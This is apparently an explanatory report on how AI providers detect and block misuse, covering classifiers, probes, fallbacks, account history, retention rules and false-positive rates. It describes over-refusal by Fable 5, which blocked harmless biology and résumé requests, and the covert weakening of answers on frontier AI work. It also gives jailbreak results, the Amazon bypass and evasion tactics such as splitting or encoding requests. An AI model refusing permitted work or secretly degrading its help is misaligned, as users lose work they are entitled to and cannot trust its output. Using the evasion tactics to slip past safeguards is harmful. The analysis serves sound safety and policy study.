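When the probe's score passes a threshold, a larger classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 examines the exchange. The final score weights the probe at 55% and the larger classifier at 45%. Combining them works better than using either alone, partly because they tend to make different mistakes. A false alarm from the probe uses some extra computing but doesn't by itself block the user, so Anthropic can make the probe sensitive.

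Anthropic tested the system on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 in a shadow deployment, meaning the system scored traffic without acting on the results. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. At that rate, 500 in every million exchanges would be refused. Some of the flagged exchanges may have been real attempts to get weapons information, so 0.05% is not the false-positive rate.

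Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on this system and made about 198,000 attempts. They found one high-risk jailbreak, after 30 hours, and no universal jailbreak that got all eight questions answered in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. At the older design's rate, the same number of attempts would have produced about four high-risk jailbreaks. The result is encouraging, but it depends on very few successes. Expert testers outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks in an intermediate version, using automated tools and considerable effort.

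The refusal rate appears to have fallen from 0.38% to 0.05% in a year, and the paper presents it that way. However, the researchers also measured their own version of the older design on production traffic, and it refused only 0.073%. Their results for all four designs give a fairer comparison:

| Design | Computing cost, older design = 100 | High-risk jailbreaks per 100,000 attempts | Production traffic refused |
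|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Older design, with separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 1.9 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then larger classifier | 27.8 | 0.9 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then larger classifier | 3.5 | 0.5 | 0.050% |

On this comparison, refusals fell by about a third, although the final design produced slightly more refusals than the two before it. Computing use fell far more. All these figures come from Anthropic and concern weapons of mass destruction, which few users ever ask about. They are a poor guide to how often a cybersecurity filter would interrupt programmers, whose ordinary work resembles an attack much more closely.

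### Probes for cybersecurity

Google has published error rates for the harder case. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested probes that look for hacking requests in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They report that their findings helped Google deploy probes in public versions of Gemini. Google says it also uses automated systems and human reviews to look for misuse after a product launches.

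Attacks were hardest to detect in long prompts. A user can give Gemini around a million tokens, enough for several software projects, and place one harmful request among them. A simple probe that averaged its scores over the whole prompt missed 99% of these attacks because the harmless code lowered the average. One design that relied on the highest-scoring tokens instead flagged 82% of harmless long prompts. The researchers chose a probe that averages scores over stretches of ten tokens and uses the highest average. It missed 3% of the long attacks and flagged 1.2% of the harmless long prompts.

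Its other results varied widely with the kind of prompt:

| Kind of prompt | Error rate of the selected probe |
|---|---:|
| Ordinary short coding requests | 0.7% wrongly flagged |
| Harmless short questions about security | 6.7% wrongly flagged |
| Plain short requests for attacks | 8.6% missed |
| Attacks that build up over several messages | 26% missed |
| Attacks that another model rewrote as part of a story | 42% missed |

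The gap between the first two rows partly reflects how the researchers chose to set the threshold. They counted a false alarm on an unrelated request as ten times as bad as a missed attack, and 25 times as bad as a false alarm on a harmless security question. This protects the great majority of users, who never ask about hacking, but means that more of the mistakes affect people who do.

Google's researchers also combined the probe with a full language model, but divided the work differently from Anthropic. They accept the probe's decision when its score is very low or very high, and send only the cases in between to the language model. Sending about 8% of cases to the language model produced fewer weighted errors than using either method alone, although the margins of uncertainty were wide. In another comparison, the combination did better than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone and cost about a fiftieth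 as much.

Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that none of this does much against attackers who keep adjusting their prompts. The detectors they studied also check only prompts, so they cannot use the model's reply to catch a prompt that looks harmless. The error rates come from test sets for a model that Google has since replaced, and Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page now lists Gemini 4 Argon. These rates show what is difficult for this kind of detector to classify, but not how often Gemini wrongly flags people today.

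A more recent study suggests that probes can do better. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) trained one for Beam, a model from their company, Reflection AI. They divided long sessions into segments and labelled each one harmful or harmless, rather than labelling whole conversations. They also gave the probe a running memory, so its score for each token reflects earlier messages. It can flag a harmful request, let the model's refusal through and flag the conversation again if the model later starts to help.

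The probe caught 93.1% of harmful segments, while a separate language model that read the text caught 72.7%. The researchers had set both to flag no more than 5% of a group of deliberately difficult harmless sessions, so that rate does not predict how often ordinary users would be flagged. Running the probe on an additional processor slowed Beam's output by only 0.6% with 64 people using it at once.

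Alfano and colleagues also replayed attacks that outside testers had made against Beam. The attacks' estimated success rate fell from 8.27% to 0.56% if every flag counted as a block. The replay does not account for real attackers trying something else after being blocked.

### OpenAI's checks on GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI combines these methods in GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. The company rates Astra's cybersecurity abilities as "Critical", its highest level, because the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

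OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) first describes refusal training, which includes practice resisting jailbreaks. With no other safeguard running, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in one set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests. For biology, OpenAI trains the model's refusals separately from its classifiers to make their mistakes less alike, so a prompt that gets past one is less likely to get past the other.

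OpenAI runs a fast classifier outside the model to check whether a conversation concerns cybersecurity or dangerous biology and chemistry. If it does, the conversation goes to a "safety reasoner", a language model trained to compare answers with the company's written categories and block the high-risk ones. A biology student's question about viruses could easily trigger the classifier, but the answer would be blocked only if the reasoner classified it as high-risk.

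Astra also has the activation classifiers that OpenAI introduced two months earlier for its GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra models. When the activations suggest that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the answer while a separate check examines it, then resumes or blocks it. OpenAI uses this for higher-risk cases. It has to train new classifiers for each model because activation patterns differ.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that, on a difficult set of test cases, the monitoring for that earlier model family flagged 94.8% of the high-risk biology examples but only 80.6% of the cybersecurity ones. In cybersecurity, checking the prompt alone caught 74.9% and checking the answer alone caught 79.8%, so using both helped a little. These tests did not measure false alarms. OpenAI also reports that the UK AI Security Institute, which had unusually detailed access to the safeguards,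 found universal cybersecurity jailbreaks in every round of its testing.

A person can also spread a harmful project over many harmless-looking requests. OpenAI has a safeguard called safety context, which combines warning signs from several conversations. The company tested it with Astra on conversations about self-harm and violence, where a single message typically doesn't show what the user intends.

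OpenAI also uses account history in cybersecurity. *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that the company applies stricter model behaviour to accounts it assesses as higher risk and gives its monitoring systems more context about them. According to the system card, Astra refuses most of the dual-use help it would normally give when the stricter setting is on. Two people can therefore get different answers to the same question because of what they asked before.

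This can spare ordinary users, because OpenAI doesn't have to apply its strictest rules to everyone. But a mistaken rating is more serious than a mistaken block, because the rating also affects later requests. OpenAI's examples of worrying behaviour include repeated attempts to combine software flaws into an attack, large-scale searches for such flaws and a pattern of escalation towards harm. OpenAI says its thresholds for acting vary between products and will keep changing. A user who suddenly gets more refusals may struggle to work out why.

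### What account history adds

A single flag is weak evidence of bad intent because most users are harmless and every filter makes mistakes, but several flags from the same user can be much stronger evidence. Suppose a filter wrongly flags one harmless request in 1,000 and catches half of all harmful ones. An ordinary user who sends 200 requests in a month has about an 18% chance of at least one false alarm. If the mistakes are independent of each other, the chance of five or more false alarms is about two in a million. Someone who sends 20 harmful requests would set off the filter about ten times.

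This calculation is weak because it assumes that mistakes are independent. A penetration tester who asks about attacks all day, or a novelist writing about a poisoner, may trigger the same mistake repeatedly and could accumulate as many flags as a criminal. Account history is good at distinguishing a persistent user from someone who asked one odd question, but it doesn't show why the user persisted. OpenAI calls account-level enforcement "a coarse tool" for dual-use work and acknowledges that its automated systems may flag valuable defensive uses.

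A user's requests after a block can help show whether they are trying to manipulate the model. Someone who rewords a refused question once may have been unclear, but a user who translates it, hides it in code and then asks for it in pieces is probably trying to defeat the filter. A researcher testing the safeguards would do the same. Human reviewers can consider this context, and OpenAI sends some accounts to them after a more detailed automated review.

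Attackers can avoid building up a record by splitting their work among several accounts or providers. OpenAI's description of the threat includes users who combine permitted steps across sessions, accounts and products. One account can also serve many people. If a company builds a homework helper on OpenAI's model, thousands of students may use it through the company's account. OpenAI lets such companies attach an identifier to each end user's requests so that OpenAI can act against one student without cutting off the rest.

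To look for patterns over time, a provider also has to keep records. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, it began requiring 30 days of data retention for all traffic to that model and others of similar or greater ability. It said the records would help it find new jailbreaks, detect attacks spread over many requests, and identify false positives. Anthropic promised not to train new models on the data, to log every time an employee looks at it, and to delete it after 30 days in almost all cases. The requirement applies even to business customers whose requests have never triggered a filter.

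## What happens to a user whose prompt is flagged?

A user whose prompt is flagged may get a refusal, part of an answer, an answer from a weaker model, or a task that stops halfway. After repeated flags, the provider may warn the user or close the account. An innocent user will care most about how much help they can still get and how easily they can get the mistake corrected.

| Outcome | What the user is told | What help remains | How to correct a mistake |
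|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The chatbot will not help, sometimes with a reason | None on that request | Reword the question or add context |
| Partial safe answer | Usually, what the model is leaving out | General guidance without the risky details | Add context, though this may not change the limit |
| Fallback | Which model answered | An answer from a weaker model | Reword, or wait for the provider to improve its filter |
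| Paused or stopped task | In an app, that an action needs review | The rest of the task, if it resumes | Approve the action or restart the task |
| Warning | That the request seems to break the rules | The rest of the service | Find out which rule, and dispute it if possible |
| Suspension | That the account is closed | None | Appeal, if the provider allows it |

### Judging the answer instead of the asker

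OpenAI used to train its models to either comply with a sensitive request or refuse it, depending largely on what the user seemed to intend. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) describe a weakness of this approach: whether a user gets an answer can depend on how technical the request sounds. The researchers gave OpenAI's o3 model two requests for the same information about igniting a firework composition from a distance. o3 answered the one that read like an engineering exercise, giving figures and recommended parts, but refused the one that began "Tell me how to light a pyrogen at a distance".

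The OpenAI researchers propose safe-completion training, which is based on the model's answer rather than the user's presumed intent. The model first learns from examples when to answer in full, when to give general guidance without operational details, and when to decline with a reason and some alternatives. Reinforcement learning then makes the kinds of answers that earn a high reward more likely. Each answer gets a safety score *s* and a helpfulness score *h*, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is *h* × *s*.

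Suppose a detailed set of dangerous instructions scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, which gives a reward of 0. A bare refusal might score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, which gives 0.1. An answer that explains the general principle and suggests a safer way to reach the user's goal might score 0.6 for helpfulness and 0.9 for safety, which gives 0.54, so training favours it over the other two. The helpfulness score includes indirect help, such as a clear explanation of why the model is declining.

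Under OpenAI's old rules on illegal activity, the model had to refuse anything that looked like a request for advice on wrongdoing. It now considers whether the answer would make harm materially easier, so a user who asks how car thieves work can get a broad overview. The model still refuses if the user states a harmful intent, such as wanting to blow up a building, even if the information would otherwise be acceptable.

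Yuan and colleagues tested safe-completion training on about 9,000 sensitive prompts from real ChatGPT traffic, with AI models grading the answers. They trained two versions of a small reasoning model that differed only in their safety training. The safe-completion version was safer on dual-use prompts and about as safe on the rest. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which had safe-completion training. GPT-5 Thinking gave safe answers more often, by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones. The two models differ in many other ways, so this comparison is less informative about the training method.

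Human reviewers then compared answers to 2,000 prompts about illegal activity without knowing which model wrote them:

| Comparison | Answers rated safe | Judged the more helpful of the pair |
|---|---:|---:|
| Small model, refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Small model, safe-completion training | 90% | 53% |
| o3, refusal training | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking, safe-completion training | 90% | 56% |

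Helpfulness improved much more than safety. The unsafe answers also became less harmful. Among unsafe answers to a set of biology prompts, graders rated 14.7% of GPT-5's as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

Part of the improvement comes from better refusals. On the AI graders' four-point helpfulness scale, a bare refusal scores 1 and general safety advice scores 2, so a model can gain a point without helping with the task. That advice is still more useful to the user than a one-line apology.

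Some users get less help, however. GPT-5 declined to give figures for the technical version of the firework question and instead suggested safety standards, manufacturers' data and a checklist for suppliers. A licensed display operator whom o3 would have helped now has to look the numbers up. Safe-completion training makes clever wording less effective by applying the same limit to everyone who asks.

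*ALTSTEER* (August 2026) steers a model towards explanations and constructive alternatives when it refuses, without changing which prompts it refuses. The paper distinguishes this aim from replacing refusals with other safe content. A user wrongly refused under this approach would still be refused, but would get a more useful reply.

### An answer from a weaker model

Anthropic's fallback to another model gives the user more help than a refusal would. Claude Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which only vetted partners can use, but it has extra classifiers for subjects such as cybersecurity and biology. When one of these classifiers flags a request in Anthropic's own apps, an Opus model answers instead and the user sees a notice naming that model, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026).

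When a developer's software connects directly to the model, Anthropic by default blocks a flagged request and returns a reason and a category. The developer can write code to try another model or turn on automatic fallback. If the developer has done neither, a customer may find that the software doesn't work.

For many requests the substitution hardly matters. A student who asks how vaccines work will get a good answer from Opus. The loss is greater when the task needs the stronger model, and varies a lot by task. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* compares the September 2026 version of Fable with Opus 5 on several tests. Fable 5.1 scored 77.9% on a test of operating a computer and Opus 5 scored 75.4%, while on scientific research tasks the scores were 52.6% and 29.0%. These tests do not consist of flagged requests, so they give only a rough idea of what a flagged user loses.

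Anthropic deliberately sends flagged requests to a less capable model, Opus, because the fallback would be a poor safeguard if Opus were just as useful to an attacker. The fallback also affects legitimate specialists. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) acknowledges that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development, because requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5. Fable 5.1 can look for software vulnerabilities, but Anthropic still redirects requests to do penetration testing or to write exploits, which are programs that take advantage of those vulnerabilities.

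A user who thinks the filter has made a mistake can reword the request, though doing so repeatedly may look like an attempt to find a jailbreak. Only the provider can make a lasting correction. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked, then rewrote the filter's rules with advice from experts and retrained it. This had cut biology fallbacks by about 85% by August, too late for users who had needed an answer in June.

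### The hidden limits on Fable 5

When Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, one restriction came without a notice. It covered frontier AI development, such as building the systems that train the largest language models or designing chips for them. Fable 5 still answered these requests, but Anthropic deliberately made its help less effective.

According to the original system card, Anthropic could respond to a flagged prompt by altering it, adjusting the model's activations to push its behaviour in a chosen direction, or using a lightly retrained version of the model. Anthropic has since replaced this passage, but Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* reproduces it. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, an online commentary on the system card, quotes the company's estimate that these measures would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

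Anthropic said it was worried about speeding up other developers, who might build equally dangerous systems with weaker safeguards. Its terms already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models, and it wanted to avoid helping the companies most willing to break those terms. It later added a national security reason. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes a spokesperson saying the safeguards would stop Claude from optimising chips developed by foreign adversaries.

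Anthropic had disclosed the restriction in only one paragraph of a 319-page document, but researchers found it within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) records the reaction. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, called it "secret sabotage" and said it strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast.ai, pointed out that Anthropic could still use its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else, so the frontier would keep advancing and Anthropic's lead would grow.

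Howard's objection would apply even if Anthropic had shown every user a notice. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models and writes Interconnects, was more concerned about the concealment. He found the visible filters for cybersecurity and biology frustrating but accepted that Anthropic was entitled to use them. But he could not accept Anthropic making a model less intelligent without telling him, and he said he could no longer trust the model for his own work.

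The 0.03% figure understates how far this harm reached. When a model gives a poor answer, a programmer normally assumes the error is unintentional and asks again or checks the code. If the provider may have weakened the answer on purpose, asking again may not help, and the programmer can't find out whether it did. An AI developer whose requests Anthropic never altered would have had the same doubt, because they couldn't tell a weakened answer from an ordinary bad one.

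Anthropic had a serious reason for hiding the limits. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the company's explanation that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. An attacker who sees a fallback notice knows the attempt has failed and can keep rewording it until the notice disappears. To withstand this, the filter has to catch many variations, including some harmless ones. Without a notice, the attacker has to work out from the quality of the answer whether the limit was active. Anthropic said that hiding the safeguards let it target them more narrowly and release the model quickly with very few false positives.

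That argument was weaker here than it might be elsewhere. Anthropic had already announced that the limits existed, and it wanted to stop AI developers, who are unusually able to measure whether a model's help has got worse. They could compare its code with another model's, or run both and see which performed better. Hiding the limits would have slowed down the developers it wanted to stop, but it would also have left honest developers with fewer ways to protect themselves.

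On 10 June, the day after the launch, Anthropic announced that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 and that developers using its API would receive a reason. It apologised and said it had "made the wrong tradeoff". It also warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. Some people doing ordinary machine learning would therefore get Opus 4.8 instead of Fable 5 on requests that the hidden system would not have flagged.

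For most of those users, this was probably still an improvement. A mistaken fallback gives them a weaker answer to one request, and they can take the question to another provider. Commentators still disagreed about whether Anthropic should restrict the subject at all. Willison welcomed the notices but wanted the company to drop the whole category. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* defends Anthropic's right not to help rivals build frontier models and treats the concealment as the serious mistake. Lambert credited Anthropic with changing quickly but said this had not fully restored trust.

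### Tasks that stop halfway

An AI agent's task may be interrupted even if the user asked for nothing suspicious. Agents carry out long series of actions, such as editing files and running programs, and may take actions the user never requested. OpenAI runs a monitor alongside GPT-6 Astra that checks the model's reasoning and actions for unauthorised behaviour and can automatically stop those actions.

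If the monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, the user may get a chance to review the action before the agent continues. A mistaken pause is then among the easiest errors on the list to correct, because the user knows what the task is for and can respond immediately. A task running through the API stops instead, so a company that leaves an agent working overnight could find in the morning that it did nothing after the first hour.

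OpenAI warns that its safety checks may interrupt legitimate work, including long-running agent tasks and tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. Rewording the prompt may not help much in these cases, since the monitor reacts to what the agent did.

### Warnings and suspensions

Warnings and suspensions target the user's conduct rather than a single answer. A warning leaves the service available, but an honest user can change course only if they can tell which request caused it. In 2024, someone who asked Copilot Designer for a picture of a "pro-choice" person and got its general notice about policy violations would have had little idea what to avoid next time.

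A mistaken suspension harms the user far more than a blocked prompt does, so the provider should need stronger evidence to suspend an account. Automated systems can help find that evidence. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes one that Anthropic has used since June. After Claude replies, the system asks it to assess the conversation. Claude states whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm the request involves and whether Claude refused it, then adds a short explanation and a priority score for human review.

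On Fable 5, this caught 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. Its false-positive rate was 1%, which would mean 10,000 mistaken flags in a million harmless conversations. That may be acceptable for deciding which conversations to examine further, but it is far too high for closing accounts automatically. Because the comparison was with another automated system, it does not show how often a careful human reviewer would agree.

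If the provider accepts appeals, an appeal is most likely to correct a mistake when the user knows which conversations were flagged and someone at the company considers the explanation. A penetration tester could then produce a contract with the client whose network they were testing, and a novelist could show the chapter they were writing. If the provider cites only a broad rule, the user has to guess which of several hundred conversations to explain. But telling users exactly what triggered a suspension could also help a real attacker avoid detection with a new account.

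### How long the provider keeps the conversation

Investigations and appeals both depend on records. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, the 30-day retention rule for Fable 5 changed little for people on consumer plans, because the company already kept their conversations. The rule did affect organisations that had arranged for Anthropic not to keep any of their data.

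By default, no Anthropic employee can read the retained conversations, but a small group of approved reviewers can gain access if an automated system flags one. Anthropic may also keep flagged material beyond the 30 days, for up to two years, according to CX Today's *Fable 5's Double Exposure*. Someone flagged by mistake can therefore lose privacy as well as an answer. Deleting unflagged conversations protects users, but it may remove harmless ones that would have put the flagged one in context.

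The rule caused immediate problems for businesses. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* advised companies that the rule overrode their zero-retention agreements and that they could not opt out. CX Today reports that Microsoft effectively restricted its employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers examined the new requirements. Customers could keep their old terms by staying with older Claude models. A bank or law firm with strict confidentiality duties might have had to give up the best model because other people could misuse it.

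Less than three months later, Anthropic announced an alternative called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says that more than 100 businesses helped design it, including some of the largest US banks. A customer can keep the monitoring data in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys. Automated systems search recent activity for signs of serious misuse, such as stolen login details or attempts to develop cyberattacks, and send any flags to the customer, whose staff decide what to do. No Anthropic employee has to read the conversations. Anthropic charges nothing for this, but the customer pays its cloud provider for storage.

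Having a company's own staff review its flags works well when a thief or a rogue employee misuses the company's account, because the company wants to catch them. It would be a much weaker check if the company itself were the abuser. Anthropic limits the system to eligible customers, and its real-time classifiers still apply to them. If an employee's prompt is flagged by mistake, it may now go to their employer instead of a stranger at Anthropic, which some people would like even less.

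Anthropic planned to introduce the system in phases from autumn 2026. Anthropic's *Covered Models* says eligible organisations can meanwhile use Fable models with zero retention for internal business applications. The company is therefore temporarily doing without records from these customers that it treated as essential in June. It may have good reason to consider these customers low-risk, but the exception suggests that the original rule covered more businesses than it needed to. Individual subscribers have no equivalent option, and Anthropic still keeps their conversations under its consumer terms.

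## Why are harmless requests blocked, and how often?

Even a very accurate filter blocks more harmless requests than malicious ones, because malicious ones are so rare. Suppose a chatbot receives 10 million requests in a day, and 100 of them come from people planning serious harm. Its filter blocks 99% of those and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the rest. That is 99 malicious requests and about 50,000 harmless ones, so only about one in 500 blocked requests is malicious.

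If a filter checks 10 million harmless requests and wrongly flags 0.05% of them, it stops about 5,000. Anthropic's weapons filters flagged about 0.05% of traffic in their trial run. If the filter also stops 100 malicious requests, it stops 50 harmless requests for every malicious one. For malicious requests to make up half of what it stops, it could wrongly flag only one in every 100,000 harmless requests.

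The share of malicious requests in all traffic, called the base rate, matters as much as a filter's accuracy. If 10,000 of 10 million requests were malicious, and a filter stopped 9,900 of them along with 50,000 harmless ones, about one in six flagged requests would be malicious. A provider can only estimate its base rate, because it sees what people ask but has to guess why.

The provider may still be right to block the flagged requests, depending on how serious the harm is. Stopping 99 people with a workable plan to poison a city may justify wasting a minute of 50,000 people's time, but stopping 99 requests for rude poems clearly would not.

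### Weighing the two kinds of mistake

Call the chance that a request is malicious *p*, the harm that blocking a malicious request prevents *H*, and the loss to an innocent user from a mistaken block *B*. Answering the request carries an expected harm of *p* × *H*. Blocking it carries an expected loss of (1 − *p*) × *B*, because the sender is innocent with probability 1 − *p*. The provider should block when

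*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *B*

or, rearranged, when *p* is greater than *B* / (*B* + *H*).

*H* is smaller than the damage from the worst imaginable disaster, because it also depends on how much the answer helps. If an attack would do $10 billion of damage, and the answer raises a malicious user's chance of carrying it out by one in 10,000, *H* is $1 million. If a mistaken block wastes $1 worth of an innocent user's time, the provider should block any request with more than about a one-in-a-million chance of being malicious, even if that means turning away half a million innocent people to stop one attacker.

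Blocking prevents less harm if attackers can get the same answer elsewhere. If 99 out of 100 blocked attackers would find it in a textbook or another chatbot, blocking prevents only a hundredth of the harm. *H* drops to $10,000, and the provider should block only when the chance of malice is above about one in 10,000. This is why it matters how much a jailbreak adds to the tools an attacker already has, which is called capability gain.

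The table applies the rule to the 10 million requests, still with *B* at $1. Each cell gives the harm prevented, then the loss to innocent users.

| *H* | Filter with 0.5% mistakes | Filter with 0.05% mistakes | Block everyone |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| $100 | $9,900 / $50,000 | $9,900 / $5,000 | $10,000 / $10 million |
| $10,000 | $990,000 / $50,000 | $990,000 / $5,000 | $1 million / $10 million |
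| $1 million | $99 million / $50,000 | $99 million / $5,000 | $100 million / $10 million |

Only the more precise filter is worth running when the stakes are lowest. When they are highest, blocking everyone is better than blocking no one, but worse than using a working filter. The filter already prevents $99 million of harm, so blocking the other 9.95 million or so requests would prevent only $1 million more and cost nearly $10 million. A blanket block therefore makes sense mainly when the stakes are very high and the provider has no filter it trusts.

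These dollar figures are invented, and nobody has good real ones. The rule still helps identify what people disagree about. Someone who finds a biology filter absurd may doubt that many attackers exist or that the answers would help them, or may think the provider has underestimated how much harm a mistaken block does.

Wrongly blocking a harmless request hurts some users much more than others. A curious reader loses a minute, while a patient trying to understand a lab result the night before an appointment could go in without understanding it. Falling back to a second-best model reduces the harm because the user still gets an answer, and Anthropic calls this a far better experience than a refusal. But because each mistake then does less harm, the provider has reason to flag more requests and less reason to be careful about which ones it flags.

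The provider also bears only part of the harm, since outsiders suffer most of the damage from an attack and users lose time when a filter blocks a harmless request. Competition gives the provider some reason to care about users. Joseph Perla, whose company routes requests between AI models, said his users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of the interventions, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

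### Why jailbreaks widen the safety margin

Filters typically score each request, and the provider chooses the score at which to block. If plain requests for help with a cyberattack score about 0.9 and nearly all ordinary programming requests score below 0.8, blocking everything above 0.8 would catch the attacks with few mistakes. An attacker might then reword a request until it scores 0.7. Lowering the cut-off to 0.6 would catch the reworded request, but it would also block every harmless request that scores between 0.6 and 0.8. These harmless requests make up the safety margin.

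The margin also limits what an attacker gains from a minor jailbreak, which unlocks only something in the margin, such as a routine debugging task. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. The company also blocks ambiguous cybersecurity requests, such as looking for flaws in software, and the margin extends beyond those.

People who manipulate prompts therefore do make the filter more restrictive for people who don't. In the example, if nobody disguised a request, the provider could leave the cut-off at 0.8, and users whose requests score between 0.6 and 0.8 would get their answers. But the provider decides how wide to make the margin and how much effort to put into a filter that needs a smaller margin.

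The Amazon bypass in June 2026 shows how a jailbreak can lead a provider to widen its safety margin even when the jailbreak does little harm. Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. Anthropic then tested weaker models, including its own Opus 4.8 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and found that they could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

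If that is right, *H* was close to zero for those outputs, since anyone could have got them from another model. By the rule above, even a small increase in false positives would outweigh the benefit of blocking them. Anthropic tightened the filter anyway. It had other reasons to act. The government order that took the model offline had followed the report of the bypass, and a technique that reaches harmless material today might reach something worse after more work. Still, programmers had more harmless requests blocked because of a fix to a problem that the company itself considered minor.

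A wider margin doesn't have to cause more mistakes if the filter improves. Anthropic widened the cybersecurity margin again for Fable 5.1 because the model is better at hacking, but it reports fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch. In the example, harmless code that used to score 0.65 might now score 0.3, so even a lower cut-off would block less of it. False positives also fell partly because Anthropic now permits some of the work it used to block.

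### Why Fable 5 launched with biology almost closed

Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. When it launched Fable 5, it sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8 instead. Anthropic said it no longer trusted the narrow approach because it was worried about well-resourced attackers who wanted help with risky research, and because its models had become much better at real scientific work.

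One of its tests involved adeno-associated viruses, which scientists use to carry gene therapies into the body. The models had to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the virus's outer shell. Anthropic's models did better than sophisticated systems built specifically for proteins, even though Anthropic had not trained them for this task. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

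The wording of a biology request often doesn't reveal its purpose. For example, scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it, and the blood pressure drug captopril came from work on toxic components of snake venom. An attacker can use this overlap to present a dangerous task as ordinary drug research. Anthropic therefore argues that a filter must cover a good deal of legitimate science to be useful.

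This is a good argument for restricting virology but a poor one for restricting school biology, where the answers are in any textbook and an attacker gains nothing. The reason for blocking elementary questions is that Anthropic did not yet have a filter that could reliably separate them from dangerous ones. The company says it could instead have delayed Fable 5 for weeks or months while it built a better filter.

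Compared with delaying the launch, the blanket block was arguably fair even to biologists, who could still use Opus 4.8 while everyone else got the new model sooner. This argument weakens the longer a temporary block lasts, because the inconvenience to users grows and a company that has already launched its product has less commercial pressure to finish the filter. The improved version arrived on 7 August, about two months after the launch.

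Fable 5's filter blocked some harmless requests. *It blocked us at 'hello ' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* lists users' bug reports, including one that Fable 5 refused to help edit the résumé of an "Application Security Architect". Derya Unutmaz, an immunologist at the Jackson Laboratory for Genomic Medicine, complained that the filter flagged the word "cancer" as a biosecurity risk. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some users' sessions stopped in the middle of a task and that the blocking became a running joke. Even after the August update, one observer joked that Fable 5 still wouldn't explain human reproduction.

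Reports like these prove that the mistakes happened, and the mistakes are consistent with a filter that covered almost the whole subject. The reports can't show how common the mistakes were, because people don't file bug reports when they get a normal answer.

### What the published figures count

Anthropic has published more about its false positives than most providers, but its three best-known figures measure different things.

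| Figure | What it measures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Under 5% of sessions, June 2026 | Sessions in which a Fable 5 safeguard triggered | How many triggers were mistakes, and which users they affected |
| About 85% fewer biology fallbacks, August 2026 | The change since launch | The rate before and after |
| About 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session, September 2026 | The change for users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool | The rate before and after, and how much of the fall came from new permissions |

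The 5% figure is the share of sessions that triggered a fallback, not the share of requests or users. A session can contain one question or a whole afternoon's work, so flagging 5% of requests would be far worse. The share of users who ever saw a fallback could also be higher than 5%. If each session had an independent 5% chance of triggering one, someone with 20 sessions a month would have a 64% chance of seeing at least one that month. In practice, triggers cluster among people who keep asking about the same subjects, so some users would see many and most would see none.

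The figure also includes both mistakes and correct decisions. Some of those sessions must have involved real attempts at misuse, and others involved work that Anthropic meant to restrict. In the system card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic describes false positives as uses that the classifier "is not intended to block". By that definition, sending a vaccine researcher to a weaker model is not a false positive if Anthropic intended to restrict vaccine research, though the researcher may reasonably disagree.

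The 85% reduction doesn't show how often biology fallbacks still occur unless the starting rate is known. If they occurred in 4% of sessions at launch, an 85% cut would leave 0.6%. If they occurred in 1%, it would leave 0.15%. Anthropic has also described the reduction in two ways. In August it said its tests showed 85% fewer biology-related fallbacks across its products, a figure that covers all biology requests. In September it said the filter fired 85% less often on harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine, which are only some of those requests.

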